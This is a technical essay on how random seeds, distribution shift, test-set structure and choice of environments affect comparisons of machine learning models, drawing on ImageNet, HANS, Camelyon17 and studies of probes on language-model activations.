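Jordan applied the estimator to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. He trained a small image network 60,000 times, with 64 passes through the training data in each run. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.149 points, and independent changes alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points.

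A simpler experiment with the same runs confirmed that the best seeds had an advantage only on that test set. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half beat the average of all runs by only 0.02 points on the second, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second. Results on individual images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

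This stability depends on long enough training. After four passes through the data, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points. Fine-tuning can also produce large run-to-run variation without any shift. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a dataset for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. True accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one.

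To study the effect of a shift, Jordan trained ResNet-18, an image network, 1,000 times on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. He tested every run on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on four other test sets with the same kinds of objects.

| Test set | Relation to the training data | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Same distribution | 0.034 points |
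| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, intended to match | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual settings and positions | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions, many like sketches | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 points |

The variance between runs on ImageNet-Sketch is 13 times that on ImageNet-V2 and 57 times that on the validation set, but it is still small in absolute terms. The difference between two single runs on ImageNet-Sketch would have a standard deviation of 0.36 points, so a two-point gap between recipes with this much variation would be hard to attribute to the seeds.

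Hardly any seed did well across distribution shifts in general. Runs that did well on ImageNet-Sketch tended to do slightly better on ImageNet-R, and accuracy on one explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other. For every other pair of test sets, it explained less than 1%.

Language models have shown much larger effects. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT ten times and split the variance of its scores on many test sets into two parts. The table gives the square root of each part in percentage points, so only the squares of these values add up to the total variance.

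| Test set | Total | Independent part | Covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MNLI, other genres | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| EQUATE, numerical reasoning, natural text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| EQUATE, numerical reasoning, synthetic text | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |
| Numerical stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

The independent part accounts for less than 1% of the variance on HANS and more than half on MNLI. The total for HANS looks small beside the 17 points for swapped subjects and objects because it averages over six categories of sentences, five of which were fairly steady in the experiment by McCoy and colleagues. A standard deviation of 12 points in one of the six categories adds only about 2 points to the standard deviation of the average.

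Other models showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues tested eight models and corrected for the different sizes of the test sets. The most extreme case was the large version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT pretrained on ten times as much data. Its scores on the numerical stress test varied 27 times as much as its scores on MNLI.

### Behavior that the training data leave open

D'Amour and colleagues attribute this variation to underspecification. A training recipe is underspecified if it could produce many different models with about equally good ID accuracy. If these models behave differently under a shift, and nothing in training favors one over another, then arbitrary details such as the seed determine which behavior the user gets.

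D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The two pairs fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 6% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts 30%. In their simulations, the value of $D$ at which fitting started determined which of many such forecasts the procedure returned.

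Something similar can happen in logistic regression with one weight per input feature. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of a training input, so if a feature is zero in all the training data, its weight keeps its random starting value. That weight has no effect on ID accuracy, but it affects the prediction for any shifted example that contains the feature. Jordan cites Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024), who analyzed logistic regression and found that shifts to inputs unlike any in the training data make predictions depend more on the starting weights. He takes the contrast between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2 as confirmation that this also happens in neural networks. But in the main text of his paper, he says the reason for the extra variation is unknown.

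The contrast is weak evidence for this mechanism, since any theory in which larger shifts cause more variation would predict it. The simple version of the mechanism also cannot apply unchanged to Jordan's ImageNet training, which included weight decay. Weight decay keeps pulling weights toward zero, and in logistic regression this would erase the starting value of an unused weight.

The broader claim, that runs with equal ID accuracy differ systematically under a shift, has better support. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 runs of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on ImageNet. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of them, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The runs' ranking on ordinary photographs barely predicted their ranking on the pixelated ones.

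On ObjectNet, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.2 points, but this was still larger than expected if chance distributed the errors among the runs (p = 0.002). The spread on ordinary ImageNet photographs was consistent with chance (p = 0.203). Distributing the errors by chance removes the covariance, so this comparison tests for the same thing as Jordan's estimator.

Their experiment with retinal photographs is closer to the hospital example. Ten runs of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the seed for fine-tuning. How well they ranked patients by risk varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. The difference remained in a test that allowed for the sizes of the two sets (p = 0.007). This allowance was needed because the new camera contributed only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, and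 greater sampling error could have produced the same pattern.

If underspecification causes the variation, runs should differ most where the training data allow more than one rule. HANS partly fits this prediction. The runs by McCoy and colleagues scored between 93% and 98% on examples where the shortcut based on shared words gives the right answer, and where a model using the shortcut therefore agrees with one that analyzes the syntax. The same runs scored between 5% and 55% on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

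HANS also tests two related shortcuts. One assumes that a sentence implies every unbroken sequence of words within it, and the other that it implies every complete clause within it. On examples where these shortcuts give the wrong answer, nearly all runs failed, with average accuracies of 5% and 13% and standard deviations of 2 and 4 points. Missing information in the training data is therefore not enough to make runs differ. The training procedure must also not strongly favor one of the rules that fit the data, because strongly favoring the wrong rule makes every run fail in the same way.

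McCoy and colleagues conjecture that training can end in many different local minima, settings of the weights that no small change would improve. If these are about equally easy to reach, the starting weights and the order of the examples decide where a run ends up. To reduce this variation, they suggest models with stronger built-in preferences, or training data that cover more kinds of sentences. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS and on the numerical stress test also fluctuated strongly within a single run, sometimes from one saved checkpoint to the next, while accuracy on MNLI hardly moved. Part of the difference between runs may therefore come from when training stopped, in addition to any lasting difference in what the runs learned.

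More pretraining does not reliably remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned Big Transfer, an image model pretrained on much more data, 30 times from the same checkpoint. On pixelated images, the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was 0.8 points, a third of that for ResNet-50. On images with distorted contrast, it was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. The second difference is partly a floor effect, since ResNet-50 got only 9% of those images right and its accuracy had little room to vary, whereas Big Transfer got 46% right.

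### Test examples that change together

Zhou and colleagues put more emphasis on the test sets as a source of variation. Researchers often generate tests of a single linguistic skill from templates, so many examples share their structure and most of their vocabulary. If one run handles one of these examples differently from other runs, it probably handles all of them differently. The score then varies a lot between runs even if only a narrow part of the model's behavior differs.

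Two observations support this. Zhou and colleagues arranged the HANS examples by template, plotted the correlations between predictions, and saw clear blocks of examples that changed together during training. These blocks coincided with the templates. The second observation comes from EQUATE, whose natural and synthetic halves test similar skills. The covariance part is 0.31 points for the natural text and 3.45 for the synthetic text, but the halves also differ in difficulty, since BERT averaged about 60% on the natural half and 41% on the synthetic one.

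Near-duplicates within a template cannot explain all of the variation on HANS. In the results from McCoy and colleagues, the most variable category contains five sentence types, including swapped subjects and objects, passives and relative clauses. Accuracy on these types had standard deviations of 17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 points across runs. The standard deviation of their average would be 6.4 points if the types varied independently and 13.0 if they were perfectly correlated. The measured value was 12, which implies an average correlation of about 0.8 between types. Runs that did well on one type tended to do well on others, as one would expect if runs differed in how much they relied on shared words.

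The pair of HANS examples with the highest covariance across runs supports the same conclusion. One example begins with a clause introduced by "though", the other reports what a lawyer thought, and their right answers are opposite. Their covariance was 0.278, the highest value that ten runs can produce with the usual sample formula, so the same five runs got both examples right and the other five got both wrong.

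Similar examples do create a problem for Jordan's estimator, which assumes that the test examples are independent draws. If a test has few templates, many of its pairs of examples come from the same template, and their high covariances raise the estimate. The estimate is then right for more sentences from these templates but too high for sentences from new ones. The same applies to patches from the same slide. Researchers can correct for this by averaging only over pairs from different groups:

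$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{new groups}} = \text{average of } \text{Cov}(C_i,C_j) \text{ over pairs } i,j \text{ from different templates or slides}$$

If this average is much lower than the average over all pairs, near-duplicates account for much of the apparent variation. The ImageNet results suggest that some variation would usually remain, because accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch varied more than in-distribution accuracy did, and neither dataset comes from templates.

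### Calibration

Jordan's mathematics suggests a further explanation, based on a property called class-wise calibration. If the runs have this property, then among all the images that 30% of runs classify as cats, 30% really are cats. The same holds for every other percentage and class.

With two classes, calibration determines the independent part of the variance. Suppose a share $q$ of runs calls an image positive, and the image is positive with probability $q$. A random run then makes an error with probability

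$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

Whichever label is right, the variance of the error between runs is $q(1-q)$, half as much. Averaging over all images gives an independent part of $\text{err}/(2n)$, where err is the recipe's average error rate, and the expected variance of the score is

$$\text{E}\big[\text{Var}(\text{score})\big] = \frac{\text{err}}{2n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\sigma^2$$

With a 5% error rate and 1,000 examples, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Jordan tested the formula, without the second term, on 511 two-class tasks that he made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes. Its predictions explained 99.6% of the differences between tasks.

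Calibration may keep the accuracies of different runs close together in-distribution, and they may differ more when a shift destroys it. Suppose the runs disagree about a group of similar patches, half of which contain tumor. A run that labels the whole group "healthy" and a run that labels it all "tumor" each get half the patches right. If the group at a new hospital contains only healthy patches, the first run gets them all right and the second gets them all wrong.

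Jordan does not claim this, and his theorem does not imply it, because the theorem fixes the first term but does not constrain $\sigma^2$. Suppose half of all runs classify every patch in the group correctly and the other half classify every patch wrongly. Half the runs then predict a tumor in each patch, and half the patches contain one, so the runs are calibrated on this group even though each run's accuracy on it is either 100% or 0%.

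Accuracy can also be steady across runs that aren't calibrated. If runs are class-wise calibrated, the rate at which two of them disagree equals their error rate. On MNLI, pairs of runs by McCoy and colleagues disagreed on 6.9% of examples but had an error rate of about 16%. The ResNet-50 runs by D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet photographs and misclassified 24.1%. Both sets of runs had steady ID accuracy, though neither was class-wise calibrated. On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 50.9% of images and misclassified 74.1%, so the ratio of disagreement to error was about the same as without the shift.

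D'Amour and colleagues found that two of their retinal models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on the unfamiliar one. This calibration concerns each model's own confidence, which is a different property from agreement among runs. The result is further evidence that the models differ under the shift, but it doesn't explain why.

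### Shifts with little variation between runs

Underspecification is the best supported of these explanations, but it does not predict how much accuracy will vary on a given shift. Some shifts hardly increase the variation. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, BERT's accuracy varied as little between runs on MNLI pairs from new genres as on pairs from the training genres. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, the accuracy of ResNet-50 runs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points on artificially brightened images, compared with 2.4 on pixelated ones.

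For tables of data, such as hospital records or survey answers, there is indirect evidence that seeds may matter little. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 kinds of models on 15 tasks with real shifts. ID accuracy and the change in how common each answer was together explained 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy, leaving 1% for the seed and everything else. But most of the variance comes from differences between very dissimilar tasks, so even 1% of it could include a spread of a point or more between runs on one task.

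A recipe can also give steady results in most runs and fail badly in a few. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained image models with five seeds per recipe to decide whether two objects in a picture are identical, and tested them on other kinds of objects. One of their best recipes fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, on random squiggles. Four of its runs reached nearly 100% on all the unfamiliar kinds of objects, and the fifth scored much lower. Another CLIP-based recipe used a different architecture and trained on handwritten characters, and two of its five runs failed this way.

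Only two recipes in the study split this way, and each was the best for its architecture at generalizing to new objects. Similarly, accuracy on HANS varied most on sentence types that some runs had learned to handle. If no run finds the general rule, all of them score about equally badly.

A standard deviation is a poor summary of such results, and the median, which Tartaglini and colleagues report in their main tables, hides the failures. A small number of runs may also include no failures. If one run in five fails, the chance of seeing no failure in five runs is 33%.

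A small number of runs also gives only a rough estimate of the spread, even when true accuracies are roughly normally distributed. In that case, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten runs, the number Zhou and colleagues used, and 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate with four runs, as in Schröder's 2026 experiment with Qwen3-4B. The larger experiments described here used models from 2023 or earlier, so new measurements are needed before applying their figures to current language models.

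### One run of each recipe at the new hospital

In the hospital example, the true accuracy of recipe A had an estimated standard deviation of 3.0 points between runs. If recipe B varies as much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{3.0^2 + 3.0^2} \approx 4.2 \text{ points}$$

B's lead of 2.5 points is well within this range. More than half the time, even two runs of the same recipe would differ in true accuracy by at least that much. The assumed spread is not extreme, since Koh and colleagues reported one of 6.4 points for Camelyon17.

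If the patches are independent, the paired standard error of B's lead is 1.1 points. Adding the variance between seeds gives a standard error of 4.4 points for the difference between the recipes, and a 95% interval from −6.1 to 11.1. Using the clustered standard error of 2.1 points instead widens the interval only slightly, to −6.8 to 11.8. Labeling more patches could not reduce the standard error below 4.2 points, which is the seeds' contribution. Training ten runs of each recipe would reduce that contribution to 1.3 points. The seeds' contribution does not apply to a hospital choosing which of the two finished models to buy.

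Giving both recipes the same seed is unlikely to help much. Jordan trained pairs of CIFAR-10 models with identical seeds and multiplied a single weight in one of them by 1.001 early in training. After 128 passes through the data, the two models in a pair disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for models with different seeds. Two recipes usually differ by much more than one weight, so after long training a shared seed should leave their errors almost as unrelated as separate seeds would. After short training, the paired models still resembled each other somewhat more than models with different seeds did, so a shared seed might remove a little of the variation.

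## Variation between one shifted environment and the next

With ten runs of each recipe, the research group could estimate B's lead at its new hospital fairly well. But most readers of the group's paper work at other hospitals. The sample size for a claim about those hospitals is the number of hospitals tested, which here is one.

More data from the same hospital would not change this. If the group labeled a million independent patches there, the standard error of a 71% score would fall to 0.05 points. The group would know the model's accuracy at this hospital almost exactly, but it would still have only one observation of how the model does at a new hospital.

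The algebra is the same as for patches clustered on slides, with hospitals in place of slides. Let $D_E$ be B's true lead over A in environment $E$, averaged over runs, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of $D_E$ across environments. If the group averages the lead over $k$ randomly drawn environments, the choice of environments alone gives that average a variance of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k}$$

More patches and more runs reduce other parts of the variance, but not the variance between hospitals. With one hospital, the standard error for a claim about new hospitals can't fall below $\tau$, and the group can't estimate $\tau$ because estimating a standard deviation requires at least two values. Computing a confidence interval from one hospital's patches amounts to assuming that $\tau$ is zero.

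### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose the group adds a second hospital, and trains enough runs and labels enough patches to know both recipes' true accuracy at each hospital.

| True accuracy, averaged over runs | First hospital | Second hospital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 71.0% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| Recipe B | 73.5% | 80.5% | 77.0% |
| B's lead | +2.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |

Averaged over the two recipes, accuracy is 10 points higher at the second hospital. This shared environment effect cancels when the group subtracts A's accuracy from B's. If the hospitals differed in no other way, B would trail by 0.5 points at both. But B does 1.5 points better at the first hospital than the averages predict and 1.5 points worse at the second, and A does the opposite. These deviations, called the recipe-by-environment interaction, don't cancel, and here they are large enough to reverse the ranking.

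Two hospitals give only a very rough estimate of $\tau$. If they were drawn at random, the 95% interval for the average lead is −0.5 ± 38 points. With the same spread between hospitals, the margin would be ±5.3 points for five hospitals and ±2.0 points for twenty.

Individual runs can also suit one environment better than another. The amount by which the run with seed $s$ beats its recipe's average in environment $E$ has two parts:

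$$a_{R,E,s} - \bar a_{R,E} = t_s + u_{E,s}$$

Here $t_s$ is the run's advantage averaged over all environments, and $u_{E,s}$ is the run-by-environment interaction, the extra advantage it has in this one. If the interactions in two environments are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the runs' accuracies in the two environments is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(t)}{\text{Var}(t)+\text{Var}(u)}$$

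In Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet runs, this correlation was below 0.1 for all but one pair of test sets, which puts the shared part $t$ at less than a tenth of the variance between runs. Sampling error lowers these correlations, so the true share is probably somewhat larger, but most of a run's advantage in one environment did not carry over to the next.

Interactions of this kind are likely when several rules fit the training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of a model that learns to recognize birds from photographs taken in nature. It can rely on the bird's shape or on the background, and both work in-distribution, but only shape works for birds in street scenes. The paper adds that preferring color or texture over shape would be sensible for traffic signs or medical images, so neither rule is better everywhere. A tumor detector that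 relies on stain color may do well at a hospital whose stain resembles the training data and badly at one whose stain doesn't.

### Two unfamiliar hospitals in Camelyon17

Koh and colleagues trained on three of the five Camelyon17 hospitals. They used a fourth, the validation hospital, to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and kept the fifth for testing. They trained an image network called DenseNet-121 ten times, using the same recipe with different seeds. The standard deviation of 6.4 points at the test hospital is across these ten runs.

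Because of this spread, Koh and colleagues ask for ten seeds in submissions to the public Camelyon17 leaderboard, but only three for the other datasets. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the standard error of a recipe's average is 3.7 points with three seeds and 2.0 with ten. Using more seeds reduces this noise, but every submission still uses the same test hospital. They warn that testing at a single different hospital might be insufficient, because results can vary widely between hospitals.

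They describe the models as consistently accurate on new patches from the training hospitals, but the standard deviation they report there is 5.2 points, not much less than at the test hospital. The contrast between the two unfamiliar hospitals is much larger, and appears in the results for three methods meant to make models more robust. CORAL penalizes differences between hospitals in the statistics of the network's internal features. IRM penalizes features for which the best classifier differs from hospital to hospital. Group DRO concentrates on the training hospital with the highest loss. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

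| Source of the patches | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 93.7% (5.2) | 91.6% (7.7) | 95.4% (3.6) |
| Validation hospital | 85.5% (2.2) | 86.2% (1.4) | 86.2% (1.4) |
| Test hospital | 68.4% (7.3) | 64.2% (8.1) | 59.5% (7.7) |

All three methods lose 5 to 10 points at the validation hospital, where the seed hardly matters, and 25 to 36 points at the test hospital, where the seed has a large effect. A researcher with data from only one of these hospitals would reach different conclusions depending on which one it was. The small spread at the validation hospital is partly artificial, since training stopped at the point where accuracy there was highest.

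CORAL and Group DRO also swap ranks, with CORAL leading by 0.7 points at the validation hospital and trailing by 8.9 at the test hospital. With ten seeds per method, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.8 and 3.4 points. The lead at the validation hospital could easily be chance. The deficit at the test hospital is 2.7 standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence for a single planned comparison but is weaker here because there are several pairs of methods to choose from. The size of the gap therefore probably depends on the hospital, but these runs are not enough to establish whether the ranking really reverses.

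A newer result shows a large difference between hospitals for a single model, so the choice of seed cannot be the cause. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, used Camelyon17 to test a method for estimating averages from a few labeled examples. Their DenseNet-121 was 96.6% accurate in-distribution, 78.7% at one unfamiliar hospital and 67.3% at another. On patches of which half contained tumor, the model's average prediction was 34%, so it missed tumors more often than it raised false alarms. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that its errors varied systematically between hospitals and slides, which made it possible to correct for part of them.

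Camelyon17 is an extreme case among the *WILDS* datasets. Excluding two datasets scored on small subpopulations, Koh and colleagues find that the standard deviation between runs averages 2.6 points OOD and 2.0 points ID. They suggest that training on several environments and validating on shifted data may have kept the OOD figure low.

The number of test environments may be another reason. Averaging over $k$ environments shrinks the variance of the run-by-environment interaction to $\text{Var}(u)/k$, because a run that happens to suit one environment does not usually suit the others. RxRx1, a *WILDS* dataset of cell microscope images, has 14 test environments, each a separate batch of experiments, and a standard deviation between runs of 0.4 points. Camelyon17 has one test environment, a hospital, and a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The two datasets also differ in task, network and training,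 so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Equal ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy

If chance differences between runs caused most of the variation at the Camelyon17 test hospital, averaging several runs of each recipe should remove most of it. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with many network architectures and some simpler models. (This is not the Miller who recommended clustered standard errors for language benchmarks.) On many other shifts, OOD accuracy closely followed a straight line in ID accuracy once both were rescaled. On Camelyon17 the relation was weak, and models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%.

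They measured the strength of the relation by $R^2$, the share of the variance in OOD accuracy that the line explains. For single runs it was 0.40. Averaging ten runs divides the seeds' contribution to the variance by ten. If seeds caused all the scatter around the line, and ID accuracy hardly varied between runs, the averages should have an $R^2$ of

$$\frac{R^2}{R^2 + (1-R^2)/10}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to three kinds of training that Miller and colleagues compared.

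| Training | $R^2$, single runs | $R^2$, averages of ten runs | Expected if seeds caused all the scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Random changes of color | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

For models trained from scratch, averaging made no difference, so most of the scatter must come from lasting differences between recipes, such as the architecture. Some recipes do better at this hospital than their ID accuracy suggests, and others do worse. With a single test hospital, it is impossible to tell whether the same recipes would also do better or worse than expected at other hospitals.

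The third row shows models trained on patches whose colors the researchers had randomly altered to imitate the visual differences between hospitals. Their accuracy at the test hospital was higher and varied less, and averaging over seeds removed nearly all the remaining scatter. Models trained with different recipes may rely on stain color to different degrees, which would explain why their accuracy differed at a hospital with an unusual stain. All the models trained with altered colors had fairly high ID accuracy, so Miller and colleagues don't know whether the relation would hold for weaker ones.

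### Few slides, many patches

Miller and colleagues also suspected that the test set itself contributed to the variation, because all its patches come from only ten slides. To find out whether such repetition can have this effect, they reproduced it with ordinary photographs. They trained models to tell airplanes from cats and tested them on one set of photographs from the training distribution and one from a shifted distribution. They built each test set from only $k$ photographs per class, adding altered copies of these until it had 10,000 images.

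With one or two photographs per class, OOD accuracy varied widely among models with similar ID accuracy, and the line fit poorly ($R^2 = 0.66$). With 100 or 500 photographs per class, OOD accuracy varied much less and the line fit much better ($R^2 = 0.94$). Repeating photographs in the training set instead had a far smaller effect. Even when models were trained on altered copies of two photographs per class, $R^2$ was 0.89.

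The experiment shows that a repetitive test set is enough to produce scatter like that in Camelyon17, even when the number of test images stays at 10,000. It doesn't show how much of the Camelyon17 scatter arises this way. Ten slides of tissue contain far more variety than two photographs. The experiment also made both test sets repetitive, and errors in measured ID accuracy weaken the fit as well.

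The color experiment is evidence that the slides are not the only cause, because the models trained with altered colors were tested on the same ten slides and their accuracies were much less scattered. The slides and the stain probably both contribute, since having many similar patches amplifies any difference in how recipes handle the stain. With only ten slides, part of the apparent effect of the hospital could also be an effect of those particular slides. Testing on more slides from the same hospital would separate the two.

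### Datasets as environments for language models

For language models, a new environment is often a new dataset. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that predict whether a language model's answer is reliable. Probes are small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. The paper's evaluation framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test datasets fixed and makes the training data progressively less similar to them across five settings. Since the test questions stay the same, harder questions cannot explain a drop in performance from one setting to the next.

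They trained more than 2,000 probes and measured how well each one ranks answers from reliable to unreliable, rather than its accuracy. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The table shows two methods on datasets with short answers. SAPLMA reads activations from the model's middle layer, and HUQ-SATMD combines a probe with the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The last two columns give the standard deviation among all eleven probe-based methods for the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, calculated from the published scores.

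| Training data for the probe | SAPLMA, Llama | HUQ-SATMD, Llama | Spread, Llama | Spread, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

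The spread between methods was wider under every shift than without one, but it did not grow steadily with the size of the shift. On datasets with long answers it shrank, and for Llama it fell from 0.09 without a shift to 0.05 under the largest shift, because nearly every method dropped to about chance.

The ranking also depended on the shift. HUQ-SATMD was clearly better than SAPLMA in the second row and worse in the three rows below it. The same happened with Gemma. Researchers who tested only the mildest shift would recommend HUQ-SATMD for robustness, while those who tested any of the others would recommend SAPLMA.

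Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work on these probes and found that 54% of the papers tested only one type of shift, and no two used the same combination of OOD datasets. Disagreements about whether probes are robust may therefore come from the choice of shift as much as from the probes.

Each score in the table averages three test datasets. If the datasets were independent draws, averaging three would reduce the standard deviation due to dataset choice by 42% compared with using one. Averaging can also hide large exceptions. Stacey and colleagues report that one family of probes did badly on a set of science questions and another family did badly on a set of trivia questions, although results were otherwise similar across datasets.

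### Leaving out whole datasets

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train on all their datasets except one, test on that one as the unfamiliar environment, and repeat until every dataset has been the test set once. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this method to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as instructions hidden in an e-mail that an AI agent will read. The classifiers were probes on a language model's activations, and the data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets.

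Ordinary cross-validation mixes prompts from all the datasets and holds out a random fifth at a time. Tested this way, the classifier had an AUC of 0.996, where AUC is the probability that it gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. With whole datasets held out, the AUC was 0.912. Across four language models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

One reason for the gap is that a prompt's source often reveals whether it is malicious. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier that recognizes the format of a collection of office e-mails can label all of them harmless without learning what an attack looks like. A second classifier, trained to identify a prompt's source, was right 96.6% of the time. Sources with only one kind of prompt can't explain the whole gap, because the gap was 12.5 accuracy points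 on a group of datasets that contain both kinds.

The average also hides large differences between datasets. Six of them have official test sets, so Fomin could compare the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same source with that of one that wasn't. The gap was 1.2 points for one dataset and 25.4 for another. Run-to-run variation didn't contribute to this spread, because the classifiers were probes fitted by a procedure that gives the same result every time.

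In the study, the ranking of two recipes reversed from one dataset to another. One recipe reads the activations at the last word or word fragment of the user's message, and the other reads them at the end of the formatted prompt. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the first recipe was 43% accurate and the second 65%. On a set of attacks hidden in e-mails, the first was 71% accurate and the second 29%. A researcher who held out only HarmBench would have found the second recipe 22 points ahead, even though it was 42 points behind on the e-mail attacks.

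Pooling all the prompts makes the result look far more precise than it is. The first recipe's overall accuracy on held-out datasets was 81.8%, and the standard error would be 0.1 points if the 105,000 prompts were independent. But the sample size for a claim about the next dataset is 17, because Fomin started with 18 datasets and merged two that share a source. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points across datasets, the standard error of an average over 17 is 4.9 points. This figure is approximate, because any two of the 17 classifiers share most of their training data, so their results are not fully independent. The study is a workshop paper by an author at a security company, so independent tests on other collections of prompts would be valuable.

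### Environments that nobody drew at random

The formula $\tau^2/k$ assumes that the environments are random draws from a population, and they rarely are. A standard error across environments can therefore be seen as describing random sampling that did not happen. Koh and colleagues chose the Camelyon17 test hospital because its patches looked most different from the others. Fomin used datasets that other people had published for their own purposes, and there is no list of all possible prompt datasets to draw 18 from.

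This objection is right about the interval, but it doesn't support the much narrower interval that comes from counting patches or prompts. To apply that narrower interval to other hospitals, researchers must also assume that the lead is the same at all of them, which the results from Camelyon17 and both studies of probes make implausible. Without random sampling, researchers know less about the next environment than the formula suggests, so the wider interval is if anything too narrow.

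Some shifted environments do come from a real population of environments. The *WILDS* wildlife dataset splits hundreds of cameras at random between training and testing, and Koh and colleagues treat these cameras as roughly interchangeable. The 51 batches in RxRx1 come from one laboratory that repeated the same experimental design, so that laboratory's future batches are a natural population.

Small groups of batches can still be unrepresentative. RxRx1 contains four types of cells, and models do best on the type most common in training. Models scored much lower on the validation batches, which contained relatively few cells of that type, than on the test batches. Researchers who know of such a difference can average scores within each cell type before comparing batches.

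An accuracy of 70.3% at a hospital chosen as the most unusual of five shows that a model can fail badly after a realistic shift, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. It probably underestimates accuracy at a typical hospital, given that accuracies at the validation hospital were around 86%. It also can't establish which recipe is better under milder shifts, since the ranking of the two probe methods reversed.

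When there is no population of environments to sample from, researchers can report the difference in each environment separately and draw conclusions that don't depend on random sampling. If B leads by 2.5 points at one hospital and trails by 3.5 at another, and both differences are larger than the noise from patches and seeds, then B is not better at every new hospital. This holds however the researchers chose the second hospital, because one exception is enough to refute a claim about every hospital.

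## Gains produced by choosing models, checkpoints and seeds

In the hospital example so far, the research group has reported every model it tested. Many researchers instead train a large number of models and report only one. They try several learning rates, save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) every few hundred training steps, repeat the training with new seeds, and keep the version with the highest score. If they publish the same score they used to choose that version, it will be too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good.

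### The best of k noisy scores

Suppose the group trains recipe B 20 times and publishes only the best run. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single run scores at most $x$. The best of $k$ independent runs scores at most $x$ only if all of them do, so

$$\Pr[\text{best} \le x] = F(x)^k$$

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses this formula to show that the best score is higher on average than a typical one whenever the scores vary. With 20 runs, $F(x)^{20}$ equals one half where $F(x)$ is 0.966, so half the time the best run scores above a level that only 3.4% of single runs exceed. The table gives the expected best score for normally distributed scores.

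| Runs tried | Standard deviations above the mean | Points, if the standard deviation is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
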